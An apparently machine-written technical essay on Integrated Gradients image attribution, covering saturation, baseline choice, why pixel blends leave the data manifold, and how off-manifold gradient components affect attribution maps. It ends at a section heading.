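# Pixel interpolation and latent interpolation in path-based image attribution

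## Integrated Gradients and the images between baseline and input

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class, such as goldfinch or fireboat. An attribution divides one of those scores among the pixels, giving each pixel a number for how much it contributed. The numbers form a map that a person can lay over the image. Integrated Gradients (IG) is the best known of the path methods, a family of techniques for computing such maps. It starts from a reference image that represents the absence of information, usually a black one, blends it step by step into the image under study, and adds up the classifier's gradients over all the blends.

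Only the last pixel blend between baseline and input is a photograph. A classifier trained on photographs may behave erratically on the others, in which case their gradients reveal little about how it handles real images. Several groups have therefore replaced the pixel blends with images from a generative model, which can interpolate between two pictures using compressed descriptions of them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what IG computes and guarantees.

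### The gradient, and where it goes flat

Let f denote the classifier's score for one class and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the pixel values of the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. The gradient of f at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which measures how fast the score rises when one value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the partial derivative is the feature's coefficient, which practitioners have long inspected to see what drives a prediction. The gradient is a natural thing to inspect in a neural network too, since standard software computes all of it in one backward pass.

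A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the pixels. Once the score has reached its maximum, such changes no longer move it, and the gradient is close to zero even for pixels on which the prediction depends heavily. This is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured how common it is. They took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, the standard labelled image collection, and dimmed each one from full brightness to black while recording the score that a 22-layer network called Inception gave to its top class. Every curve flattened as brightness rose, and most had flattened by one fifth of full brightness. The raw scores, taken before the squashing function at the network's output, flattened too, so that function was not the cause.

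One of their photographs shows how misleading the plain gradient can be. Inception scored it 0.994 for "reflex camera", yet most of the high-gradient pixels were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.997, so the pixels highlighted there were irrelevant to the classification.

### Adding up gradients along a path

IG answers saturation by reading the gradient at many images instead of one. Call the reference image, or baseline, b. A path is a continuous series of images γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, that begins at the baseline, γ(0) = b, and ends at the input, γ(1) = x. The attribution of pixel value i along that path is

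Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which value i changes at that point of the path. At every moment the formula multiplies the slope of the score by the movement of the pixel, and the integral collects the products. A pixel earns credit when it moves while the score is sensitive to it.

IG is the case where the path is a straight line, γ(t) = b + t(x − b). Each pixel then changes at the constant rate xᵢ − bᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

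IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

With a black baseline, all zeros, the images along the line are the input at brightness t. No computer evaluates the integral exactly. In practice one takes m evenly spaced images and averages their gradients:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b))

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. According to a tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, an accurate answer can take thousands of steps.

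How would anyone know that the sum is accurate? The path integral has a property called completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes two lines, the chain rule and then the fundamental theorem of calculus:

d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)

Σᵢ Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ d/dt f(γ(t)) dt = f(γ(1)) − f(γ(0)) = f(x) − f(b)

So one can compare the computed total with f(x) − f(b), and add steps if the two disagree.

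The 2017 paper illustrates the problem with plain gradients using a function of a single feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient at the input is 0, which would mean that x had no part in an output of 1. Along the path, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the integral is 1/2, and multiplying by x − b = 2 gives an attribution of 1, exactly f(2) − f(0). A five-step approximation uses the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.4, so the attribution is 0.8. The missing 0.2 shows that five steps are too few. With 25 steps, twelve points fall before the bend and the attribution is 0.96.

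The two-line proof of completeness requires f to be differentiable, but networks built from ReLUs have kinks. The 2017 paper requires only that f be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. That condition is too weak, because Cantor's staircase, a standard counterexample, satisfies it and climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas repaired the argument in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021). They showed that completeness holds if the steepness of f is bounded, as it is for common networks, and f is differentiable at almost every point of the path. This excludes paths that run along a kink.

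Completeness also shows where on the path the attribution comes from. If the integral stops at some t below 1, the attributions up to that point sum to f(γ(t)) − f(b), by the same two-line derivation. If a score has nearly reached its final value at one fifth of full brightness, as most did in the Inception measurements, then nearly all of the net attribution comes from images at or below that brightness. The early, dark part of the path tends to contribute most, though the proportion varies between pictures, and the score for TensorFlow's fireboat photograph levels off only at around t = 0.6.

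### What the baseline stands for

People assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the input without that cause. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended that a baseline have a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up nearly all of f(x), and that it carry no signal of its own. A near-zero score is not enough, because a tiny adversarial change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its elephant score to zero, and the attribution map may then contain artefacts of the altered image. They chose a black image and noted that pure noise would also qualify, though black might give cleaner pictures of edges.

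With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels no attribution, whatever their gradients. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, trace this to the factor xᵢ − bᵢ in the formula, which is zero when the input matches the baseline. In their example, the black parts of a killer whale stay dark on the attribution map. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. The problem also occurs outside images. Suppose a medical model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0. With an all-zero baseline, that reading gets no attribution for the model's prediction of danger.

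The alternative baselines that Sturmfels and colleagues examined each have their own bias. A blurred copy of the input represents missing detail intuitively, but blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so smooth areas tend to get little credit and fine texture a lot. Moving every pixel to whichever end of its range is further away ensures that no pixel matches the baseline, but the resulting image contains a lot of information about the original and no longer represents absence. A random noise baseline gives no credit to pixels that it happens to match. Averaging the maps from many baselines reduces the effect of these chance matches. A variant called expected gradients draws the baselines from the training images, which treats a missing pixel as one that could have had any of the values found in the data. Averaging takes more computation because the sum needs more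 samples to converge.

The choice of baseline can affect results more than the choice of method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests plain IG on 500 ImageNet images using DiffID, which measures how the classifier's confidence changes as pixels are revealed and removed in order of attribution. Scores are higher when the top pixels change confidence most. IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with a uniform image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper promotes a rival path, but that is unlikely to explain why IG's score nearly doubled with a change of baseline. These scores don't establish that blur is the right choice. In tests by Sturmfels and colleagues, the blurred baseline did particularly well when the test itself removed pixels by blurring them, and they declined to name a winner. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated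 Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines on a modified form of IG and found that their effect on the stability of the maps depended on the network. Black is still commonly used, for instance in *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which follows a straight path from a black image to the input in 50 to 300 steps.

### Why a straight line

The endpoints determine the total attribution, but how it is split among pixels depends on the path. For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The straight line gives each feature 1/2. The curve γ(t) = (t, t²) has the same endpoints but gives 1/3 to the first feature and 2/3 to the second. Both splits add up to 1, so both satisfy completeness, and that property alone gives no reason to prefer either.

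In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues gave two reasons for using the straight line. It is the simplest path to write down, and it preserves symmetry. This means that if swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, they get equal attributions. The curve above fails this condition. The paper also claims that the straight line is the only path method that preserves symmetry, which is too strong. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that bends the path only when the two features have different values in the baseline or in the input, so the condition never applies to a bent path. They called their example artificial and did not consider it a reason to give up the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, later found sets of conditions that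 only IG satisfies within a class of attribution methods.

This argument leaves out the training data. Symmetry and completeness are conditions on f over all of pixel space, and they apply equally to regions full of photographs and regions that contain none.

The 2017 paper raises the problem of unfamiliar inputs only for a competing method, Shapley–Shubik, which switches features one at a time from their baseline value to their input value and averages over all possible orders. Some of the resulting mixed inputs could be "very different from anything seen during training", and the three researchers speculated that this might produce artefacts. In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) report the remark as a speculation about paths in general and add that it could apply to straight lines as well. The extension to straight lines is their own, but it is fair. Sturmfels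 and colleagues also observe that IG's blends lie outside the training distribution, barring some odd assumption about the data.

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues, the inventors of Integrated Gradients, expected Inception to cope with the changes in brightness between baseline and input, since its training set presumably contained some dark photographs. They also speculated that inputs outside the training set might not be a problem, because scaling up from a suitable baseline switches on the network's ReLUs one after another and so covers most of what contributes to the prediction. The brightness argument works only for a black baseline, because blending an image with a blurred copy, noise or another photograph does not simply dim it.

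### The data manifold and the latent code

To judge how far a blend is from real photographs, we need some idea of where photographs lie in pixel space. Choosing 150,528 pixel values at random almost always produces static. Real images vary in far fewer ways, such as when an object turns, the light shifts or the camera comes closer. The manifold hypothesis, which Jha and colleagues cite as the reason for their concern, holds that such data lie close to a curved set with many fewer dimensions than the space around it. This set is called the data manifold, and images away from it are off-manifold. A straight line between two points of a curved set will generally leave it, as a tunnel between two cities leaves the surface of the earth. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate the consequence for IG with a line from a zero baseline whose first stretch lies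 outside the data, where training does not constrain the gradients. The hypothesis is still an assumption. Nobody has an equation for the set of all photographs, so methods designed to stay near it have to learn a substitute from examples.

The usual substitute is a pair of neural networks. One, the encoder, turns an image into a much shorter list of numbers. The list can't hold every pixel, so training pushes the encoder to keep what distinguishes one image from another and drop what can be filled in.

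The short list is the latent code. Its entries need not correspond to anything a person would name, and nearby codes are useful only if they represent similar images. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encourages this by training both networks so that the codes of the training images follow a simple distribution, typically a bell curve in each coordinate. The aim is for a point between two codes to also represent a plausible image.

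The decoder maps a code back to an image. The images it can produce form a set with at most as many dimensions as the code has entries, and this set serves as the learned approximation of the data manifold. Decoding each point on a path through latent codes gives a series of images that can replace γ in the path integral. But the decoder seldom reproduces the encoder's input exactly. Because of this difference, called the reconstruction gap, a decoded path may end close to the image being explained without reaching it, which affects completeness.

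## Why averaging pixels produces unnatural images

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. Photographs do not form a convex set in pixel space, so some blends of two photographs are not plausible photographs. A row of seven pixels is enough to show why.

### One bar becomes two

Take the set of black images that contain a single bright bar, one pixel wide. A pixel has the value 1 where the bar is and 0 elsewhere. One image has its bar at the second pixel, the other at the sixth:

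a = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

b = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)

(a + b)/2 = (0, ½, 0, 0, 0, ½, 0)

The average has two half-bright bars, so it does not belong to the set. It differs from a by ½ at two pixels, so the Euclidean distance between them (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) is √(¼ + ¼) = 0.71. The distance to b is the same. Every other one-bar image has its bar where the average is dark, so its distance is √(¼ + ¼ + 1) = 1.22. The nearest one-bar images to the average are therefore a and b, which are 1.41 apart.

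A person asked to draw the image halfway between a and b would probably draw one bar at the fourth pixel. That image is among those at distance 1.22 from the midpoint of the straight line, and no other point on the line is closer to it. Pixel averaging cannot produce this image because the fourth pixel is black in both a and b, so it stays black in every mixture.

Similarly, averaging two photographs of a street taken a step apart turns one lamp post into two faint ones. The set of photographs has no definition as sharp as "one bar", and some real scenes do add two views together, such as a shop window that reflects the street over the goods behind it. But such blends are rare among photographs. A classifier learns from what is common in its training set, and see-through lamp posts are uncommon there.

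### The loss of contrast

Blending also makes images flatter. Suppose that two images have the same variance σ², meaning the average squared deviation of the pixel values from the image's own mean, and take the standard deviation σ as the measure of contrast. Let ρ be the correlation between the two images across pixels. Write u and v for the deviations of corresponding pixels from their means. In a blend with share α of the first image and 1 − α of the second, the deviation is αu + (1−α)v. Squaring it and averaging over all pixels gives

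α² · mean(u²) + (1−α)² · mean(v²) + 2α(1−α) · mean(uv)

The first two means are σ² and the third is ρσ², so the variance of the blend is

σ²[α² + (1−α)² + 2α(1−α)ρ]

At the midpoint, this reduces to σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Two unrelated photographs have a correlation near zero, so their average keeps half the variance and 71% (√½) of the contrast. With a correlation of 0.5, the average keeps 87% of the contrast. Two images that differ only in overall brightness have ρ = 1, so their average loses no contrast.

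At the other extreme, a photograph and its negative have ρ = −1, and their average is a uniform grey. *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues, 2012) uses this pair to show that pixel distance can be a poor measure of similarity in content. Inverting black and white preserves the shapes in an image, so a description of its content would need to change in only one entry. In pixel space, nearly every value has to change at once, and the region between the two images contains almost no real images.

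Spherical interpolation can restore some of the contrast that averaging removes. It follows an arc instead of a straight line and so preserves the length of the vector. At the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, it gives each a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this technique, which users of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, apply to pairs of heavily noised images. The results often look more natural than those of linear interpolation, but the technique assumes that both endpoints resemble random noise. Applied to the two bars, it gives (0, 0.71, 0, 0, 0, 0.71, 0), which still has two bars and is 0.77 from either original. Low contrast is the lesser problem, since ordinary photographs taken in fog also have it.

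### Double edges and ghosts

An edge is a jump in value between neighbouring pixels. Averaging is linear, so each jump in the blend is the weighted sum of the jumps at the same place in the two originals. The blend therefore keeps the edges of both pictures in place, but makes them weaker. An object that has moved between the pictures gets two outlines, and the background of one picture shows through the object in the other. Photographers call this ghosting, or a double exposure. It looks unnatural because an opaque object in a real scene hides whatever is behind it.

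Averaging pixels produces unnatural results even for images without objects. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) reports that interpolating between two textures in pixel space produces double exposures. The desired result was a uniform texture with features between those of the two originals.

Ghosts appear because the straight path moves each pixel from its starting value to its final value without regard to its neighbours. When a cup slides across a table, the pixels along its leading edge take on the colour of the cup as those along its trailing edge take on the colour of the table. If natural images are treated as points on a curved surface, the tangent space describes such coordinated small changes. It is the set of directions in which one can leave a point and, for a very short step, stay on the surface. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned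 Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, point out that for natural images these directions encode correlations between pixels, such as edges and textures. A curved surface departs from its tangent directions only by an amount proportional to the square of the step length, so a short enough step must leave the surface if the part of it outside the tangent space shrinks only in proportion to its length. Kim and colleagues prove this for a method that changes some pixels while it holds others fixed. Their proof does not directly cover IG, whose straight line moves all pixels together, but there is no particular reason to expect the line from one photograph to another to start in a tangent direction.

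### How much natural images bend

Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, compared pixel blends with real transformations. They took pairs of images that differed by a shift of 8 pixels, a rotation of 4° or an enlargement of 10%, and computed the shortest path between each pair under different measures of distance. With pixel distance, the shortest path is the linear blend. For a shifted image, the middle frame of the blend differed visibly from the true midpoint, which is the same picture moved by half the distance.

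They then measured distance by the activity in a middle layer of VGG, a 16-layer image classifier. VGG is good at recognising shifted objects, but it did not represent a shift as a straight line, and the middle frames of its shortest paths were double exposures too. The researchers attributed this to the network's max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and so discards fine information about position. When they replaced it with a smoother kind of averaging, the shortest paths came close to the real shift, rotation and enlargement. With the modified network, they also recovered much of the motion in a five-frame clip from the film *Melancholia*, where the pixel blend failed. In the modified network's representation, the true shift ran close to a straight line and the pixel blend strayed much further from one. The comparison shows that the shift and the blend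 are different paths, but not how the classifier's output behaves along either.

Film also lets us measure curvature directly. If each frame is a point in pixel space and an arrow runs from each frame to the next, the curvature shows up as the angle between successive arrows. In a linear fade, this angle is always zero. If the one-pixel bar moves one place per frame, two successive arrows are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), which are 120° apart. A wider bar gives 90°, because each step changes a different pair of pixels. The angle also depends on the frame rate. When a soft-edged bar moves in tiny steps, the path turns only slightly at each step, but it turns at every one, and the path as a whole is far from straight.

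Vision scientists use this measure to test whether the brain makes video more predictable. *Straightening of natural videos through local temporal integration*, a conference abstract, summarises earlier findings that in primates, videos follow straighter paths in neural activity and perception than in the input. Another abstract, *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories*, reports that for six clips, the median curvature fell by 45.7° when viewers saw the clips at the centre of gaze, by 58.8° just outside it and by 40.4° in the periphery. The angle cannot fall below zero, so these drops imply that the clips bent sharply in pixel space. Six clips is a small sample, but the bar example suggests that any footage with moving edges will behave the same way.

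How far a blend falls off the manifold depends on how different its endpoints are, because curvature matters less over short distances. Bengio and colleagues averaged pairs of small grey photographs of faces. The average of a face and its 200th nearest neighbour in the collection showed two overlapping mouths, but the average of a face and its nearest neighbour looked no worse than interpolations made inside a neural network. In the same experiments, blends of handwritten digits from different classes passed through implausible patterns. Averaging close neighbours also loses little contrast, according to the contrast formula, because they are highly correlated.

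### What the manifold hypothesis adds

The double exposures do not depend on any theory about the set of all images, but critics of IG usually state their case in terms of one, the manifold hypothesis. Kim and colleagues assume that images lie on one smooth surface, whereas Bengio and colleagues assume that different natural classes lie on separate manifolds, with regions of very low density between them.

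Most of the evidence concerns how many dimensions natural images occupy. *MGPO* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by Pope and colleagues that images of ImageNet's scale have 26 to 43 dimensions, a tiny fraction of the number of pixel values. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an older finding that 3-by-3-pixel patches from natural images concentrate near a two-dimensional surface. *3L-D* (2026) is a collection of video frames recorded at light levels from daylight to near darkness. Its clean frames have an even lower dimension than the standard image collections, as one would expect of frames that closely resemble each other.

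These numbers depend heavily on the estimator used. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on 698 pictures of a sculpted face that varied in only three ways, two for camera position and one for lighting. The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. On 6,742 handwritten examples of the digit 1, for which the accepted range is 8 to 11, they ranged from 7.9 to 84.7. One estimator produced the highest value both times, but the other seven still ranged from 3.5 to 10 on the faces. All the estimates are far below the number of pixels (4,096 for the faces and 784 for the digits), so the broad claim still holds, but a particular figure such as 26 or 43 deserves little trust.

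The critics' argument requires the set of natural images to curve or to fall into separate pieces. Low dimension alone is not enough, because a flat plane contains every straight line between its points, however many pixels surround it. The ghosting and the video curvature are evidence that the set curves. For separate pieces, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Brown and colleagues that images of one class seem to share a connected region, while different classes occupy disconnected regions with different dimensions. *medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the consequence with a 0 and a 1, whose halfway image makes no natural sense. If the classes are disconnected, no continuous path between them can stay among natural images, whether it runs through pixels or through latent codes.

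*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) trained a VAE on faces and on photographs of house numbers, and compared straight lines between latent codes with the shortest paths along the surface of images that the decoder can produce. The shortest paths were only slightly shorter, so the paper infers that these surfaces have "very little curvature". This curvature is measured within the surface. A rolled-up sheet of paper has none, since lines ruled on the sheet remain the shortest routes along it, yet a straight line through the air between two points of the roll leaves the sheet. The finding therefore matters for the choice among latent paths, but it does not show that a pixel blend stays on the surface.

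There is also evidence that natural images do not lie on a single thin surface. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate the probability density of ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Two networks trained on non-overlapping data gave nearly identical values across images. Some images had neighbourhoods that extended a noticeable distance in every direction of pixel space, while others had neighbourhoods confined to fewer dimensions even at scales finer than the steps between stored pixel values. The number of dimensions varied with the content of the picture and the size of the neighbourhood. On this account, "off-manifold" means low probability, with no sharp boundary, and pictures in some regions of pixel space may remain probable under larger pixel-by-pixel changes than pictures in others.

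### A black baseline only dims the image

Nearly everything above concerns blends of two images that both have content, but the usual baseline has none. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a diagram in which a straight line between two points on a curved surface leaves that surface. The diagram fits a path between two photographs, whereas a path from a black baseline has a photograph at only one end.

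In the dimmed copies t·x, edges stay in place, the ratio between any two pixel values stays the same, and nothing shows through anything else, but the contrast falls to tσ. In the one-bar example, the path from black to a shows one bar at the second pixel growing brighter. These images belong to the set if we admit dim bars, which seems right for photographs, since the same scene can be bright or dark.

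A white or grey baseline makes the picture look washed out or foggy but leaves its objects intact. A blurred copy adds soft halos around edges without moving them, and noise adds grain. Only a second photograph, like those expected gradients takes from the training data, produces a true double exposure. Although expected gradients is designed to stay close to the data and has the most natural endpoints, its midpoints are among the least natural.

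The density estimates of Guth and colleagues give another reason to distinguish dimmed copies from double exposures. An image's estimated probability depended little on its luminance and was lower when its range from dark to light was wide. Dimming reduces both luminance and range, so by this measure it should not make an image improbable. High density does not guarantee familiarity, however. An almost blank picture can have a higher density than any detailed photograph and still be rare in a training set, because there are so many more possible detailed images.

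Dimmed copies become less realistic as t approaches zero. Image files store brightness on a roughly power-law scale, so halving the pixel values cuts the light to about 22%. At t = 0.2, the dimmed copy corresponds to the same scene with about 3% of the light. A real photograph at that exposure would contain camera noise and values rounded to whole steps, but the dimmed copy has neither. In a fifty-step sum, the first image compresses the range from 0 to 255 into 0 to 5.1 and would look like a black rectangle to a person.

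What the classifier receives also depends on how the software prepares its input. For VGG, as Hénaff and Simoncelli describe, the standard procedure subtracts a fixed average colour, with values of 104 for blue, 117 for green and 124 for red. A black pixel then enters the network as three large negative numbers instead of three zeros. If m is the average colour, the dimmed copy enters as

t·x − m = t(x − m) − (1−t)m

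which is a low-contrast version of the picture plus a uniform shift towards dark. With the average colour as the baseline the shift disappears and the network receives t(x − m), a pure change of contrast. The suggestion by Sundararajan and colleagues in 2016 that scaling the input switches on ReLUs one after another seems to suit this baseline better than black. Some systems instead subtract each image's own mean and divide by its own standard deviation. That cancels dimming completely, since (tx − tμ)/(tσ) = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the image's mean. Every image on the path except the black one then looks the same to the network, and the score jumps at the very start.

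Training data can include either kind of blend. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) builds on a technique called mixup, which trains a classifier on weighted averages of two images and gives each average the same mixture of their labels. These averages include double exposures, but the usual settings favour weights near 0 or 1, so roughly equal mixtures are uncommon. Augmentation, the practice of altering training images to make a network more robust, more often uses random changes of brightness and contrast. A typical setting multiplies brightness by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4, which covers the path from black only from t = 0.6 upwards. This range leaves out the darker images where most of the attribution arises for a network like Inception, whose score curves had mostly flattened by t = 0.2.

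## What unnatural intermediate images do to the gradients

The attribution uses only the gradient at each intermediate image, so an unnatural image does harm only if its gradient misrepresents how the classifier treats photographs. The argument that it does begins with how much of a classifier's behavior training determines.

### What training leaves open

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every example, as neighbouring pixels in a smooth area nearly are. The functions x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ then return the same values, so they cannot be told apart on any training or test example. Their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). All three functions rise by 1 when both features rise by 1, which is a step along the line x₁ = x₂, where the data lie. But when x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1, which is a step off that line, the functions change by 1, −1 and 5 respectively.

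The same holds at each point of a curved manifold. The gradient there splits into a tangential part, which lies in the tangent space, and a normal part, which is perpendicular to it. The classifier's values on the manifold determine the tangential part but not the normal part. If the manifold has few dimensions, most directions in pixel space are normal to it, so the normal part can easily be larger.

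In a linear model, gradient descent only adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so any part of the weights perpendicular to all the data keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights removes it. With two equal features, the penalty favours the gradient (½, ½). Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use the penalised linear model as their simplest example of a model that ignores changes off the manifold. There is no equally simple result for deep networks. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, describe the part of a trained network's gradient normal to the manifold as "essentially chosen at random" and expect it to appear as noise in the attribution map.

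They also proved that, for data on a d-dimensional manifold in a space of D pixel values, any classifier has a counterpart with identical outputs on all the data and a gradient map close to any chosen target map. The mean squared error between the gradient map and the target, after rescaling, is at most d/D. The proof covers the plain gradient and two related methods. Their experiments also include IG, and use handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The altered networks produced maps in the shape of the number 42, with a similarity to the target of about 0.8 on an index where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

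These networks were deliberately altered. They prove that a network can predict well and still have a meaningless map, but not that ordinary training produces such a map. The experiments also altered the plain gradient at ordinary test images, which involves no path, so the problem can arise without unnatural intermediate images.

In the example with two equal features, the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) stays on the data manifold, yet IG attributes 3 and −2 to the features of 3x₁ − 2x₂, and 1 and 0 to those of x₁. In general, if a path stays on the manifold, its direction γ′ is tangent to the manifold, so the normal part n of the gradient satisfies Σᵢ nᵢγᵢ′ = 0. This part adds nothing to the total attribution, but the individual products nᵢγᵢ′ can still be large, with positive values on some pixels offsetting negative ones on others.

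Away from the manifold, the data constrain neither the score nor either part of its gradient. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the best possible classifier, which computes class probabilities from the true distribution of images, is undefined there. A path that stays on the manifold avoids this additional uncertainty but keeps the normal part of the gradient. Removing the normal part requires projecting the gradient onto the tangent space. When Anders and colleagues did this, the maps became less noisy, and those of the original and altered networks looked alike. Estimating the tangent space for the projection took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10.

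### How much of an attribution lies along the data

Nobody knows the tangent space at a real photograph, so Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) made a data set with known tangent spaces in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained a VAE on MNIST, decoded random codes of ten numbers into images of 32 by 32 pixels, and labelled the images with an auxiliary classifier. Every image lies on a ten-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and the derivatives of the decoder give the tangent space at each one.

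They then trained an ordinary network on these images, to an accuracy above 99%, and computed attributions for it. They divided the length of each attribution's projection onto the tangent space by the attribution's full length. This ratio is 1 if the attribution lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For a random vector, it is about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

The plain gradient scored 0.31 on average, well above chance. Lengths combine by their squares, so only about 10% of the gradient's squared length is tangential. The ten tangent directions share that 10%, while the other 1,014 directions share 90%. In squared terms, the classifier is thus about ten times as sensitive to an average tangent direction as to an average normal one, but the normal part of the gradient is larger because there are so many more normal directions.

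High accuracy does not prevent this. During training, the tangential fraction started at chance level, rose quickly and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also constructed a problem in which a classifier makes no test errors, yet its gradient is tangential for nearly half the examples and perpendicular for nearly half. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes designed to mislead it, raised the average tangential fraction on the digits from 0.31 to 0.68.

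People find tangential maps easier to read. In 600 comparisons between the two parts of an attribution, participants judged the tangential part more structured 580 times and the normal part never. When they compared two whole attributions for the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger tangential fraction 315 times and the other 143 times, although the average fractions were close, at 0.38 and 0.32.

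A readable map can still be wrong about the classifier. A random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, although it has nothing to do with any network. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Whether it is necessary is also debatable. If a tiny adversarial change can bring a photograph's elephant score to zero, the classifier responds to directions that no natural change would take, and a noisy map may describe it accurately. Whether to filter out the noise depends on whether the user wants to know how the network responds to any change or only to changes that occur in real images.

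The study also compared attribution methods on six data sets. The sets with letters, photographs and medical images came from passing existing pictures through an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained to reproduce their input). IG was better aligned than the plain gradient on all six sets. This is some evidence against the criticism of IG, since the plain gradient comes from the image itself, while IG's gradients come mostly from pixel blends.

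However, IG also multiplies the averaged gradient by xᵢ − bᵢ, which could explain the improvement. Input × Gradient, which multiplies the gradient at the image by the pixel values and uses no other image, had the highest tangential fraction on the 32-pixel digits and on CIFAR-10. SmoothGrad did best on the letters, chest X-rays and retina photographs. It averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the image, which are almost certainly off the manifold, and does not multiply by the input. So gradients from off-manifold images can produce a better aligned map than the gradient at the image itself, at least when many are averaged and they come from images close to the original.

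### Robustness off the manifold

Adversarial training gave the most tangential gradients in these tests, and Srinivas and colleagues explain why such a link should exist. They call a classifier off-manifold robust if random changes perpendicular to the manifold have little effect on its output compared with random changes in general. Let g be the gradient and g⊥ its normal part. For a small random change u whose entries are independent with variance σ², the output changes by about g·u, and the average of its square is σ²‖g‖². If we keep only the normal part of u, the average is σ²‖g⊥‖². The ratio is

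‖g⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

which equals 1 minus the square of the tangential fraction. For very small changes, then, off-manifold robustness and tangential gradients are the same property. Fractions of 0.31 and 0.68, like those for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, correspond to ratios of about 0.90 and 0.54.

To test whether training produces this property, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing pressure towards robustness, using three methods. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder. With little or no pressure, random changes off the manifold affected the output more than random changes along it. As the pressure rose, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond some point, both sensitivities fell and accuracy fell steeply.

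They suggest that this order arises because a network must respond to some changes along the manifold in order to classify. Penalizing that response therefore conflicts with accuracy, while penalizing the response to directions normal to the manifold doesn't reduce accuracy on the training data. They have no rigorous proof that this happens in deep networks.

The gradients of the moderately robust networks also looked most like images. The researchers compared each gradient with the direction in which the image would become more probable, as estimated by a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the similarity between the two rose with robustness up to a point and then declined.

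All these measurements concern images in or near the data, and the equivalence becomes exact only as the changes shrink to zero. The measurements support the claim that an ordinary classifier's gradient has a large, poorly constrained part, but they don't test whether that part grows when a photograph is dimmed to a fifth of its brightness or mixed with another.

### Noise from the images closest to the photograph

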